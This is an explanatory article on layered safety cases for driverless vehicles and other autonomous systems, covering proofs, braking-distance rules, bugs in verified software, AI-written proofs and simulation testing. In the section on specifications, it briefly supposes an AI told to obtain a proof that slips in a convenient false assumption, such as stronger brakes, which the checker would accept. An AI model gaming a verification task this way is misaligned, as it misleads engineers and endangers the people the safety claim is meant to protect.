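# Layered safety cases for autonomous systems: formal verification, simulation, human oversight and ethics review

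## What a layered safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. "Assurance case" is the wider term, for arguments about security or any other property. Makers of driverless cars and engineers who send drones into mines both write safety cases. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles and built them around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

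A layered safety case combines several kinds of evidence in one argument. The layers here are mathematical proof, simulation testing, human oversight and ethics review. Each has weak points, so people combine them hoping that one layer will catch what another misses. This often works, but sometimes all four layers depend on the same assumption, and if that assumption is false, they all fail.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines an autonomous system as one that can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. It also describes degrees of autonomy. Under partial autonomy, the machine drives while an operator watches, ready to step in at once. Under conditional autonomy, the operator may look away but must respond to a request. Under high autonomy, the operator may leave the machine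 alone in certain circumstances, such as within a particular area. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Britain's defence science laboratory, Dstl, distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones by their ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or foresaw. This ability is the reason for building autonomous systems, but it also makes it hard to be confident in them.

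### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of claims about a system, evidence for those claims, and an argument explaining how the evidence supports them. The evidence can include test results, hazard analyses and code inspections. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes how engineers build a safety case for a driverless vehicle. They start with the top claim, that the automated driver is safe enough for the conditions in which it will work, and split it into smaller claims until evidence directly supports each of the smallest ones.

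The reasoning in a safety case is usually inductive, so the evidence supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Wagner and Carlan also distinguish a valid argument, whose premises would give enough confidence in the conclusion if they were true, from a sound one, whose premises are true as well. A safety case can therefore become unsound even if nobody edits it, because a change to the road can make a premise false.

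Many engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the current definition. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that links a goal to the goals below it, and a circle points to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context, justifications and assumptions. Arrows join the shapes without forming loops, so no claim can support itself, but one claim or item of evidence may support several claims.

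Assumptions need particular attention in a safety case. The standard defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Its example is a strategy of arguing that engineers have eliminated every hazard, which works only if they have identified every credible hazard. An assumption attached to a goal or strategy applies to the whole argument beneath it, so authors don't need to repeat it. This reduces clutter, but a specialist who works on one low branch may never look at an assumption four levels up.

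The working group itself points out that GSN documents an argument but does not establish its truth. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that the notation gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. However, a GSN diagram does let critics identify the specific part of the argument they object to.

### Why autonomy strains older certification

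Older functional safety standards rely largely on lookup tables. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022), an engineer rates the risk of a function failing, uses that rating to find a safety integrity level (SIL), and then picks development measures from a table for that level. This procedure rests on an unwritten argument that these measures are enough. The argument is reasonable for a light barrier that shuts down a machine when somebody reaches in, because the function is simple and its surroundings hardly vary.

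A robot in an open work yard, by contrast, has to perceive bicycles, forklifts and people, and predict where they will go next. If its designers did not consider a certain kind of moving object, its evasive manoeuvre may be wrong for that object even though the software meets its specification (the precise statement of required behaviour) exactly. Perception also relies on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers, which assumes that their body heat is detectable through their clothing. A thick coat can therefore cause the camera to miss a worker even though no component has failed.

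Learned components are harder to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that conventional assurance depends on near-complete understanding of how the critical parts behave. Engineers do not have that understanding of a neural network with millions or billions of trained weights. Learned models' error rates are also too high for the most demanding safety functions. At SIL 4, the most demanding level, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the usual precautions.

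Designers of ordinary cars and aircraft can rely on a person at the controls to handle a failure or a puzzling situation. A machine with nobody at the controls needs its own safe response to every fault, and its safety case must include an argument that the response works.

Developers partly address this problem by claiming safety only within a stated operational design domain (ODD), the conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) for which they designed the system. A narrower ODD makes the safety claim more modest. For example, a vehicle limited to motorways avoids the harder task of driving in a city. However, the vehicle must now also recognise when it has left the ODD.

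Regulators have moved in a similar direction. The session reports that accompany UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describe the new UN rules as relying more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Much of what the safety case should contain remains open. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of specialists, still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

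### The four layers

| Layer | Question | Typical product | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Does the model or program satisfy its specification in every case that the model allows? | A proof, or the result of an exhaustive check | The model matches the real machine; the specification is right; the checking tools are sound |
| Simulation testing | How does the system behave across many scenarios, including ones too rare or dangerous to stage? | Results for a catalogue of scenarios, with the failures | The simulator predicts the real world well enough for this use; the scenarios cover what matters; the pass rule is right |
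| Human oversight | Can a person notice trouble and act in time? | Procedures, training records, logs of interventions | The person has the information, the attention and the means to act |
| Ethics review | Who bears the risk, and is it fair to impose it on them? | A panel's findings and its conditions for use | The technical account that the panel received is true; the panel has heard from the people affected |

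The last column needs as much support as the rest of the safety case. John Rushby makes this point about proof in an overview for SRI, the Californian research institute. Formal verification shows that one formal model agrees with another, typically a model of the program with a model of what it should do. That is one item of evidence in a safety case, and other parts of the case have to show that the models match the real program and requirement, and that the version on the machine is the verified one.

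Ethics review measures nothing, but it belongs in a layered safety case because calling a system "acceptably safe" involves a judgement about what is acceptable. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that the car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a braking test can't determine which risks are unreasonable. Wagner and Carlan draw on the findings of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving to set criteria for acceptable risk, which puts the ethical question close to the top of the argument.

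The case for combining methods is strongest where a failure would be worst. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) recommends more evidence from independent verification methods as the risk rises, and treats agreement between such methods as the gold standard. Farrell and colleagues describe a project that shows what a second method can add. Its engineers studied a spacecraft arm that must grasp drifting debris. They wrote 20 requirements in a restricted, precise form of English, checked the design against them mathematically, and added runtime monitors, components that check behaviour during operation and raise an alarm or trigger a safe action. They then ran the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors detected deliberately injected faults, and the testbed revealed hardware limitations affecting requirements that had appeared to be met in simulation.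 The physical test could correct the simulation because it did not depend on the simulator's model of the hardware. The 2023 recommendation relies on this kind of independence, which is hard to achieve.

### Evidence and protection

People use "layer" to mean two things. A layer of evidence is a reason to believe that the system is safe, and a layer of protection stops harm while the system is running. For example, a proof about the braking software is evidence, and the brakes are protection. Losing the proof would give people less reason to trust the vehicle but would not change how it drives. Disconnecting the brakes would make the vehicle dangerous regardless of the evidence.

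Bloomfield and Rushby take the layered protection used in nuclear power stations as a pattern for autonomous machines. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes when the plant nears the edge of its safe range, and a separate shutdown system backs up both. The strong safety claim rests on the shutdown system alone. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. In a driverless car, the equivalents would be the main driving software, a second system devoted to safety, and a simple emergency brake that engineers can verify by conventional means.

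Human oversight can be a layer of evidence or of protection. An engineer who rides along during trials and records each time she has to take over produces evidence, while a remote supervisor who presses the stop button provides protection. One person may do both jobs in a single shift, but a careful safety case includes a separate claim for each, because a month without interventions might mean that the vehicle drove well or that the supervisor had stopped paying attention. Ethics review is nearly always evidence, though a panel can add protection indirectly by making approval conditional on a rule, such as keeping the vehicle away from a school at closing time.

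### A delivery vehicle in one district

A made-up example will make the rest easier to follow. A company wants to run a small driverless delivery vehicle in one district of a town. The ODD is the streets of that district, by day, at up to 30 km/h, in dry weather or light rain. The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe to deliver parcels within that ODD. Under it stands one claim for each layer:

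- Formal verification: whenever the sensors report a person standing in the vehicle's path, ten metres or more ahead, the control software stops the vehicle before it reaches them.
- Simulation testing: across a large catalogue of simulated trips through the district, the vehicle never hits a pedestrian who steps out ten metres or more ahead.
- Human oversight: a remote supervisor who watches the vehicle's cameras can stop it in time when it misjudges a scene.
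- Ethics review: the risk to people in the district, including the children at its primary school, is one that the company may fairly impose on them.

Each claim breaks down into narrower ones. The claim about simulation requires at least that the catalogue represents the district's traffic and that the simulated vehicle brakes as the real one does. The evidence about traffic might be several weeks of street video. The evidence about braking comes from a day on a dry test track, where engineers braked hard from 30 km/h and measured a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²).

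### One belief under all four layers

Suppose the brakes take half a second to act. Stopping distance is speed times that delay, plus the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, the vehicle covers 4.17 metres before the brakes act and 4.96 metres afterwards, a total of 9.1 metres. It would therefore stop about 0.9 metres short of a person ten metres away.

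All four layers use this result. The proof uses a deceleration of 7 m/s² as a premise. The simulator's tyre model has a friction coefficient of 0.7, which gives nearly the same deceleration. According to the supervisors' manual, the vehicle stops within about a car's length once the brakes act, and the company used this distance to work out how late supervisors can safely press the button. The ethics panel accepted 30 km/h outside the school because its members read in the briefing paper that the vehicle can stop for a child who runs out ten metres ahead.

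If light rain falls on dead leaves, the deceleration halves and the vehicle needs 14.1 metres to stop. It hits a child ten metres away at about 19 km/h.

Nobody in the story reasoned badly. The proof's conclusion follows from its premises, and the log accurately records the simulated trips. The supervisor pressed the button when the manual said to, and the panel fairly weighed the facts it had. Their agreement looked like four reasons to believe that the vehicle could stop in time, but all four relied on the same day of testing on a dry track. They had a shared assumption, which is a belief that two or more layers depend on. If it is false, it weakens all of those layers at once. When it makes several protections fail together, engineers call the result a common-cause failure.

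The same four layers would do well against other mistakes. For example, the vision software might mistake a child on a scooter for a parked object. The proof would miss this because it covers only what happens after the sensors report a person. A simulation that includes scooters might well catch it, and so might a supervisor watching the screen. Whether the layers back each other up therefore depends on the particular mistake and can hardly be judged from the number of layers.

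Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem in real designs. Some driverless cars have a second, safety-focused system that checks the actions of the first but uses the same internal model of the surroundings. If perception misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is absent from that model, so the second system does not react and safety depends on the emergency backup. Giving the second system its own sensors would be one remedy, although Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that two differing models can work side by side without false alarms. That remedy would still fail on the wet street because the second system, even with better information, would have to stop the vehicle with the same tyres.

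Shared assumptions are hard to spot partly because they are worded differently in each layer. A search of the delivery company's files for "7 m/s²" would find the proof but miss the friction coefficient, the car's length in the manual and the child in the briefing paper, which express the same assumption in other terms. Layers can also share an assumption indirectly. The panel never chose a braking figure, but it accepted the engineers' conclusion, which depended on one.

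Once someone has written the assumption down, the company can respond in several ways. A reviewer who notes beside the claim that braking may be weaker in the wet has raised a defeater, a stated reason why the claim might be wrong, and the company must answer it or accept the remaining risk. It could repeat the track test on wet leaves and lower the speed limit to match. It could exclude rain from the ODD, but the vehicle would then have to recognise wet roads, including those wet from street cleaning on a dry day. Or it could keep checking the claim in service. Wagner and Carlan recommend tying claims to safety performance indicators, measurements that reveal when a claim may be false. Here the vehicle would log its deceleration at every hard stop, which the company would think to do only if someone already suspected the brakes. If a reading fell below 7 m/s², the engineers would re-examine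 all four claims, perhaps with the fleet off the road in the meantime.

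## What formal verification proves and what it assumes

Formal verification proves that a system behaves as required if certain assumptions hold, which engineers call the assume/guarantee form. The delivery company's proof contained no mistake, but its braking figure was wrong for wet leaves, where the vehicle would have hit the child. When an assumption is false, the theorem remains true, but nobody can use it to conclude anything about the vehicle.

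A proof is still useful because it covers every case that its assumptions allow, while a test covers only one. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) distinguishes verification, which checks whether engineers built the product correctly, from validation, which checks whether they built the right product. Proof helps with verification. He uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between the engineers' model of the surroundings and the real world.

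### Five methods

In model checking, an engineer describes a system as a set of states with steps between them, and a program visits every state the system can reach. For example, the delivery vehicle can be driving, braking or stopped, its hatch can be open or shut, and a restart command can be waiting or not, which makes twelve states. The engineers want to establish that the vehicle never moves with its hatch open. Starting from a stopped vehicle with a shut hatch, the checker might find a path in which a supervisor sends a restart command, a customer opens the hatch before the command takes effect, and the vehicle drives off. The checker prints this path, known as a counterexample, and the engineers can then make the software check the hatch again just before the vehicle moves.

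If the checker finds no violation in any reachable state, the property holds for the model. Each extra yes-or-no detail can double the number of states, so thirty can give more than a billion. Engineers therefore leave details out, and the check will miss any fault in what they omit, such as a hatch sensor that always reads "shut". Farrell and colleagues describe researchers who model-checked the decision-making of Care-O-bot, a domestic robot in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. High-level rules control the robot's movement, speech and lights.

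Theorem proving can cover infinitely many cases, such as every possible speed. A person or a program writes a chain of logical steps from the assumptions to the property, and a separate program, the proof checker, accepts the chain only if each step follows from earlier ones. For example, people have proved this way that a car will not run into the car in front if it keeps a certain distance and brakes when it should.

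Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each step and calculates the chance of an outcome. Suppose the delivery vehicle tries once a second to apply its brakes after a stop command. Each attempt works with probability 0.9, does nothing with probability 0.09, and breaks the brake unit with probability 0.01. If p is the chance that the brakes eventually work, then p = 0.9 + 0.09p, because an attempt that does nothing leaves the vehicle where it started. So p is 0.9/0.91, or about 0.989, which establishes that the brakes respond with a probability of at least 0.98. This result assumes that the three input probabilities are correct and that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. If the first attempt did nothing because of ice on the discs, the second will probably do nothing either, and if retrying never helps, the chance is only 0.9.

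Neural networks have no readable rules, so engineers usually verify how the output responds to small changes in the input. A key question for Luckcuck is whether a network could classify two inputs differently even though they look identical to a person. A toy network illustrates the check. It uses the brightness of two pixels, x and y, to detect whether a person is present. It computes 2x − y and y − x, replaces any negative result with zero, and calls the two results p and q. It reports a person if p − 3q − 0.3 is above zero.

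In one photograph x is 0.6 and y is 0.3, and the engineer wants to know whether changing either by up to 0.1 could alter the network's answer. With these changes, x lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and y between 0.2 and 0.4. Then p lies between 0.6 and 1.2, and q is zero because y − x is always negative. The final score lies between 0.3 and 0.9, which is always above zero, so the network reports a person for every allowed change, including those nobody tested. In a larger network, the calculated ranges tend to grow wider than the true ones from layer to layer, so a tool may fail to prove something true. It can split the input range into smaller pieces and try again, but this takes more computing.

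This result covers only images close to one photograph. If the network had missed the person in the original, the same calculation could have guaranteed that it would miss her in those images too. A safety case must show that the network reports every pedestrian, but nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians. Engineers therefore combine this method with others. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its engineers verified the networks that interpret its sonar images and parts of the complete control loop, used simulation to check their models, and added methods for dealing with uncertainty about the surroundings. Luckcuck recommends using networks only for tasks that suit them, such as recognising objects, and making high-level decisions with explicit rules that engineers can verify.

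A runtime monitor checks a system's behaviour as it runs. In a robotics competition organised by NIST, the American standards institute, a monitor checked whether a gantry robot in a simulated warehouse kept the required distance from a human operator. Such a monitor can establish that the robot kept its distance throughout that run. Monitoring does not require a model of the whole robot, so engineers can use it around components that they cannot verify, but it depends on accurate measurements and may detect a violation too late.

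A monitor is more useful when it can trigger a safe action. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which a complex controller normally drives the car and a decision module monitors a safety condition. If the condition fails, the module switches to a simple controller that carries out a fixed safe response. It switches back once the condition holds again with some margin. For this to work, the condition must fail while there is still room to brake, so engineers need a way to calculate how much room braking requires.

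### The following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, provided such a calculation in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, provided that other road users behave within reasonable limits. They rejected the goal of never being in a crash, because a car with others on all sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into it.

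Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that an RSS rule pairs a condition, which the car can check from present positions and speeds, with a "proper response", such as braking. The theorem is that if the condition holds when the response begins, the response avoids a collision. The car therefore only has to measure the gap, rather than predict what the driver in front will do.

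For two cars in one lane, the gap must exceed

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the longest time the rear car may take to respond. The highest rate at which it might accelerate during that time is a. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car brakes at b_f at most.

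Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, reaching 21.5 m/s. The front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The table gives the result for two assumptions about the rear car's brakes.

| Part of the distance | Rear car brakes at 5 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 3.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Response time at the original speed | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
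| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Braking from 21.5 m/s to a stop | 46.2 m | 66.0 m |
| Less the front car's stopping distance | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Required gap | 31.6 m | 51.4 m |

The proof is valid in both columns, and only the assumption about the brakes differs. If a car keeps a gap of 31.6 metres because its designers assumed it could brake at 5 m/s², but its brakes manage only 3.5 m/s², it can hit the stationary car in front at about 42 km/h.

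The proof starts from the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car accelerates through its whole response time and then brakes as gently as the rule allows. Any other behaviour within the limits leaves more room. Because the front car brakes harder, once the rear car is faster it stays faster until it stops. The gap may widen at first, but once it starts to shrink it keeps shrinking until the rear car stops. It is therefore smallest either at the beginning or when the rear car stops, and the formula ensures that it is above zero at both moments.

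This covers one episode of braking, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to a whole journey by induction. The car sets off with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the car makes the proper response until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not set off again until the gap is safe. No collision can happen during any of these stretches, however many there are.

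The argument assumes that the front car's maximum braking is stronger than the rear car's minimum, an assumption Hasuo marks as crucial. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show what can happen otherwise. Suppose, in the same example, that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car, which has worn brakes, at 4. The formula gives a negative number, so the required gap is zero. The rear car would stop in a shorter distance than the front car, but it is still accelerating when the front car begins to slow down. Without an initial gap of about 2.4 metres, the two cars would collide partway through the manoeuvre. Koopman and colleagues found this kind of case through modelling and added a term to the formula to cover it. The original theorem was correct within its assumptions, but an engineer who copied only the formula could easily have used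 it outside them.

### Choosing the numbers

Safer assumptions about braking make the car less useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that their proof no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, and the rear car cannot determine the front car's actual maximum. Designers could remove the problem by assuming that the front car might stop instantly, but this would raise the gap in the example from 31.6 to 56.6 metres, and cars that followed this rule would disrupt normal traffic. They therefore want regulators to set reasonable values.

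Koopman and colleagues doubt that one set of values can cover all conditions. A car's brakes weaken when they overheat or get wet, and cold tyres grip less. On a downhill slope gravity works against the brakes, and in a bend the tyres use some of their grip to turn. The driver in front may have fitted better tyres or brakes than the manufacturer supplied. The two cars may also be on different surfaces, for instance when the first brakes on a track cleared of snow and the second is slightly to one side, on ice.

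In calculations for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with many combinations of braking ability, the required gap was about 40 metres when both had good brakes and a good surface. It was nearly 700 metres when the rear car was on ice and the front car was on a good surface. A rule that always required the longer gap would be far too cautious for a dry road.

They propose dividing the ODD into small parts, each with its own limits on conditions such as friction and slope, and proving a safe distance separately for each part. The car then switches between parts as conditions change, and might choose a more cautious one before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather. The proofs remain exact, but the car may choose the wrong part. Engineers can test how often it does, which makes the assumption easier to examine. For the delivery vehicle, they would test whether the software can tell wet leaves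 from wet asphalt.

### Verified software that still failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that have machine-checked proofs and keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs over more than eight months of reading the code, testing it, and simulating network and disk problems.

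Eleven of the bugs found in the verified distributed systems were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Verdi's developers had assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when only part of it arrived. Chapar relied on the network delivering each message only once, but the network could deliver a message twice, and the second copy could overwrite newer data. Code generated from the verified Verdi program also ran out of memory when a server had to update a machine that was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof had not considered memory limits.

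Three bugs were in the verification tools. The most alarming affected IronFleet's build program, which read the verifier's first message and ignored a second one reporting that the proving software had crashed. It could therefore approve any program, even one containing an obviously false claim. The core of the verifier, which does the reasoning, was not at fault.

The remaining two were in specifications. In a Chapar example program, a check tested a condition that was always true at that point, so it could never fail. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out a repeated request only once. The server did remove duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug because, as they understood it, the property they had set out to prove did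 not include removing duplicates. The disagreement shows that a user could expect more from a proof than its developers intended.

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols by which the computers agree with each other, which were the main subject of the proofs. One year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs contained 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs after a long search is good evidence that verification worked where the developers applied it.

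Tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, had already given a similar result in 2011. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Researchers fed randomly generated programs to eleven compilers and, according to Fonseca and colleagues, found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Six of CompCert's bugs produced wrong translations and came from its front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. Two others came from its model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number within an instruction. There were also a few crashes. The researchers found errors in the middle stages of every compiler except CompCert. The developers then extended the proof to more of the front end, and testing the new version for about six years of processor time found no wrong translations.

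Fonseca and colleagues explain why verified parts do so well. A verified part can violate its specification only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the tools contain another that hides exactly that one. Two unrelated mistakes rarely match this way, but a match is more likely when both have the same origin. For example, one engineer's mistaken belief about the brakes could end up in both the control software and the specification.

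### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs took so much work that people wrote them for only a few critical programs. Anthropic says verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI has quickly changed this. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reported that Anthropic's model Claude had written a 13-million-line, computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

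In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced similar work on everyday software. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, Claude turned existing tests for 123 open-source libraries into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points, where other programs call a library, would not cause crashes under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The work exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

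These proofs are about compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source correctly. But they assume a model of the Linux operating system and cover only programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors. They also cover only specific properties, mainly the absence of crashes, so a verified image decoder could still produce the wrong picture.

Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that an AI's invented steps do no harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to code written by hand. He thinks the hard part then becomes writing the right specification.

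### The specification as the weak point

A proof checker can check a proof against a specification, but it can't tell whether the specification is right. If an engineer specifies a distance of ten metres where the road requires fifteen, producing the proof faster doesn't correct the error. An AI told to obtain a proof might also add a convenient assumption, such as stronger brakes than the vehicle has, and the checker would accept the result. People therefore still have to read the assumptions and the property being proved, even if they never read the proof.

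Writing the specification is fairly easy for some software. "The program does not crash" means much the same for an image decoder as for a spreadsheet, which is one reason Claude could prove it for so many libraries. The specification for a driverless vehicle is harder to write because it has to cover what counts as a person in the vehicle's path and how well tyres grip on leaves. Engineers can't derive these facts about streets from the code.

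Fonseca and colleagues tested specifications with a tool that deliberately damages a program and then runs the verifier again. If a damaged program still passes, the specification has probably left something out. The tool rediscovered the missing rule about repeated requests, although for one part of the program it needed about 8,000 attempts on average. Another method is to prove consequences of the specification and check whether any are absurd. They proved that, under IronFleet's specification, a counter could reach any value after a single instruction to add one. They recommend that someone other than the specification's author write such tests, since the author would probably overlook the same things twice. For the delivery vehicle, an engineer could halve the braking force in the model and run the proof again. The proof would fail, showing her that the safety claim depends on the track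 test.

Vehicles can also meet their individual specifications and still break the rules set for the group. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which four vehicles all followed their own rules but together broke three rules of the mission. This can happen with limits on radio traffic. If each vehicle may send 500 bytes and the whole group 900, four vehicles that send 300 bytes each stay within their own limits, but the group has sent 1,200. Monitors on the individual vehicles can't detect this, however well engineers have verified them, because none of them adds up the group's total.

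A monitor that received reports from all four vehicles detected all three violations, but it depended on those reports arriving. When Kekatos and colleagues dropped a message or silenced a vehicle, a simple version of this monitor treated missing reports as if nothing was wrong, and wrongly cleared three violations across the tests. A second version tracked missing reports and returned "unknown" in those cases.

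## What simulation testing shows and where simulators mislead

Fatal crashes are so rare that a company would have to drive a vehicle an enormous distance before counting crashes became a useful check on a proof's assumptions about streets and tyres.

### Why road miles are not enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, worked out the distance. In 2013 the death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a driverless car has a death rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, the company must drive so far that a car exactly as dangerous as they are would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives

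n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years without a death to show that they match the human fatality rate, and a single death would lengthen the test. Showing that they are 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles. Less severe crashes are more common, so testing for them takes fewer miles. Police and insurers receive reports of about 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles are enough to show that the cars match that rate.

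The formula also assumes that the same car drives all the miles. Suppose a company drives 200 million miles, installs new driving software, and drives another 75 million, all without a death. If the update could have affected anything that matters, only the last 75 million miles are direct evidence about the current car. They support an upper limit of about 4 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly four times the human rate. To count the earlier miles as well, the company needs separate evidence that the update did not make the car more dangerous. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by a researcher who revisited the calculation with colleagues, says their later methods can allow for a change in the car. Strong claims are still hard to prove, and they depend heavily on how confident people were before the driving began.

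Engineers can use a simulator to repeat every test overnight after an update, and to test how a system responds to a child running into the road without putting a child in danger. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they chose the tests and how well the simulator predicts what happens in the real world.

### What each kind of test can claim

A scenario describes a road, its conditions, and how the people and vehicles on it move over time. After each run, a test oracle, which can be a rule or a person, decides whether the test passed. Engineers choose and run scenarios in several ways, and each way supports a different claim.

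| Method | How it works | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | Engineers run a fixed list of situations | The system passed these tests |
| Sampling by exposure | A program draws situations as often as they occur in traffic | An estimated failure rate |
| Importance sampling | A program draws dangerous situations too often, then corrects for it | An estimated rate of rare failures |
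| Failure search | An algorithm steers each run towards a failure | This failure can happen in the simulator |
| Log replay | The software receives recorded sensor data from real drives | The software responds correctly to these recordings |
| Learned world model | A neural network generates what the sensors would show next | Usually, which of several versions performs better |

Sampling by exposure is the most direct way to estimate a failure rate, but it spends nearly all the computing on uneventful trips. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) recommends importance sampling when failures are rare. Suppose a child runs in front of the delivery vehicle on one trip in 10,000. The company simulates 10,000 trips but puts a running child in half of them, and the vehicle hits the child 50 times. Because such trips are 5,000 times as common in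 the simulation as on the street, each collision is weighted by 1/5,000. The estimate is therefore 0.01 collisions in 10,000 trips, or one in a million. Sampling the same number of trips by exposure would have produced about one running child and probably no collision.

The estimate is only as accurate as the assumption that children run out on one trip in 10,000. If the true rate in this district is one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

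*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method of searching simulations for the most likely way a system could fail. At each moment of a simulated run, an algorithm chooses disturbances such as sensor noise, wind or a pedestrian's next step. It gets a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the disturbances were probable. Over many runs it learns which choices lead to higher rewards. Probability matters because almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into it at the last moment, and engineers learn little from that. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, and gave its developers the most likely scenarios they had found for near-collisions between two or three aircraft.

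Searching for the most likely failure does not give a failure rate. Suppose the delivery vehicle's most likely failure has a probability of one in a million per trip, and there are 300 other ways to fail, each half as likely. The total is then 151 in a million, but the search reports only the first. If the probabilities are right, the probability of the most likely failure is a minimum for the failure rate, but the true rate could be far higher. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the original method tended to return unavoidable crashes and to rediscover the same types of failure. They found a wider variety by building knowledge about driving into the reward. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) likewise reports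 that failure searches in general tend to settle on one failure. A search that finds no failures is even weaker evidence about the failure rate, because it may not have covered the conditions that cause them.

Log replay uses real sensor data, so there is no doubt about whether the images are realistic. But the recording can't respond when the new software acts differently from the car that made it. If the software brakes two seconds earlier, the images still show the original drive, and the cyclist behind keeps to her old path. In a review of 235 studies, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note that a fixed recording cannot show how a vehicle's actions change what it observes next. A learned world model can show this by generating new images in response to each action, but those images are not real sensor data.

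### The same tests in two simulators

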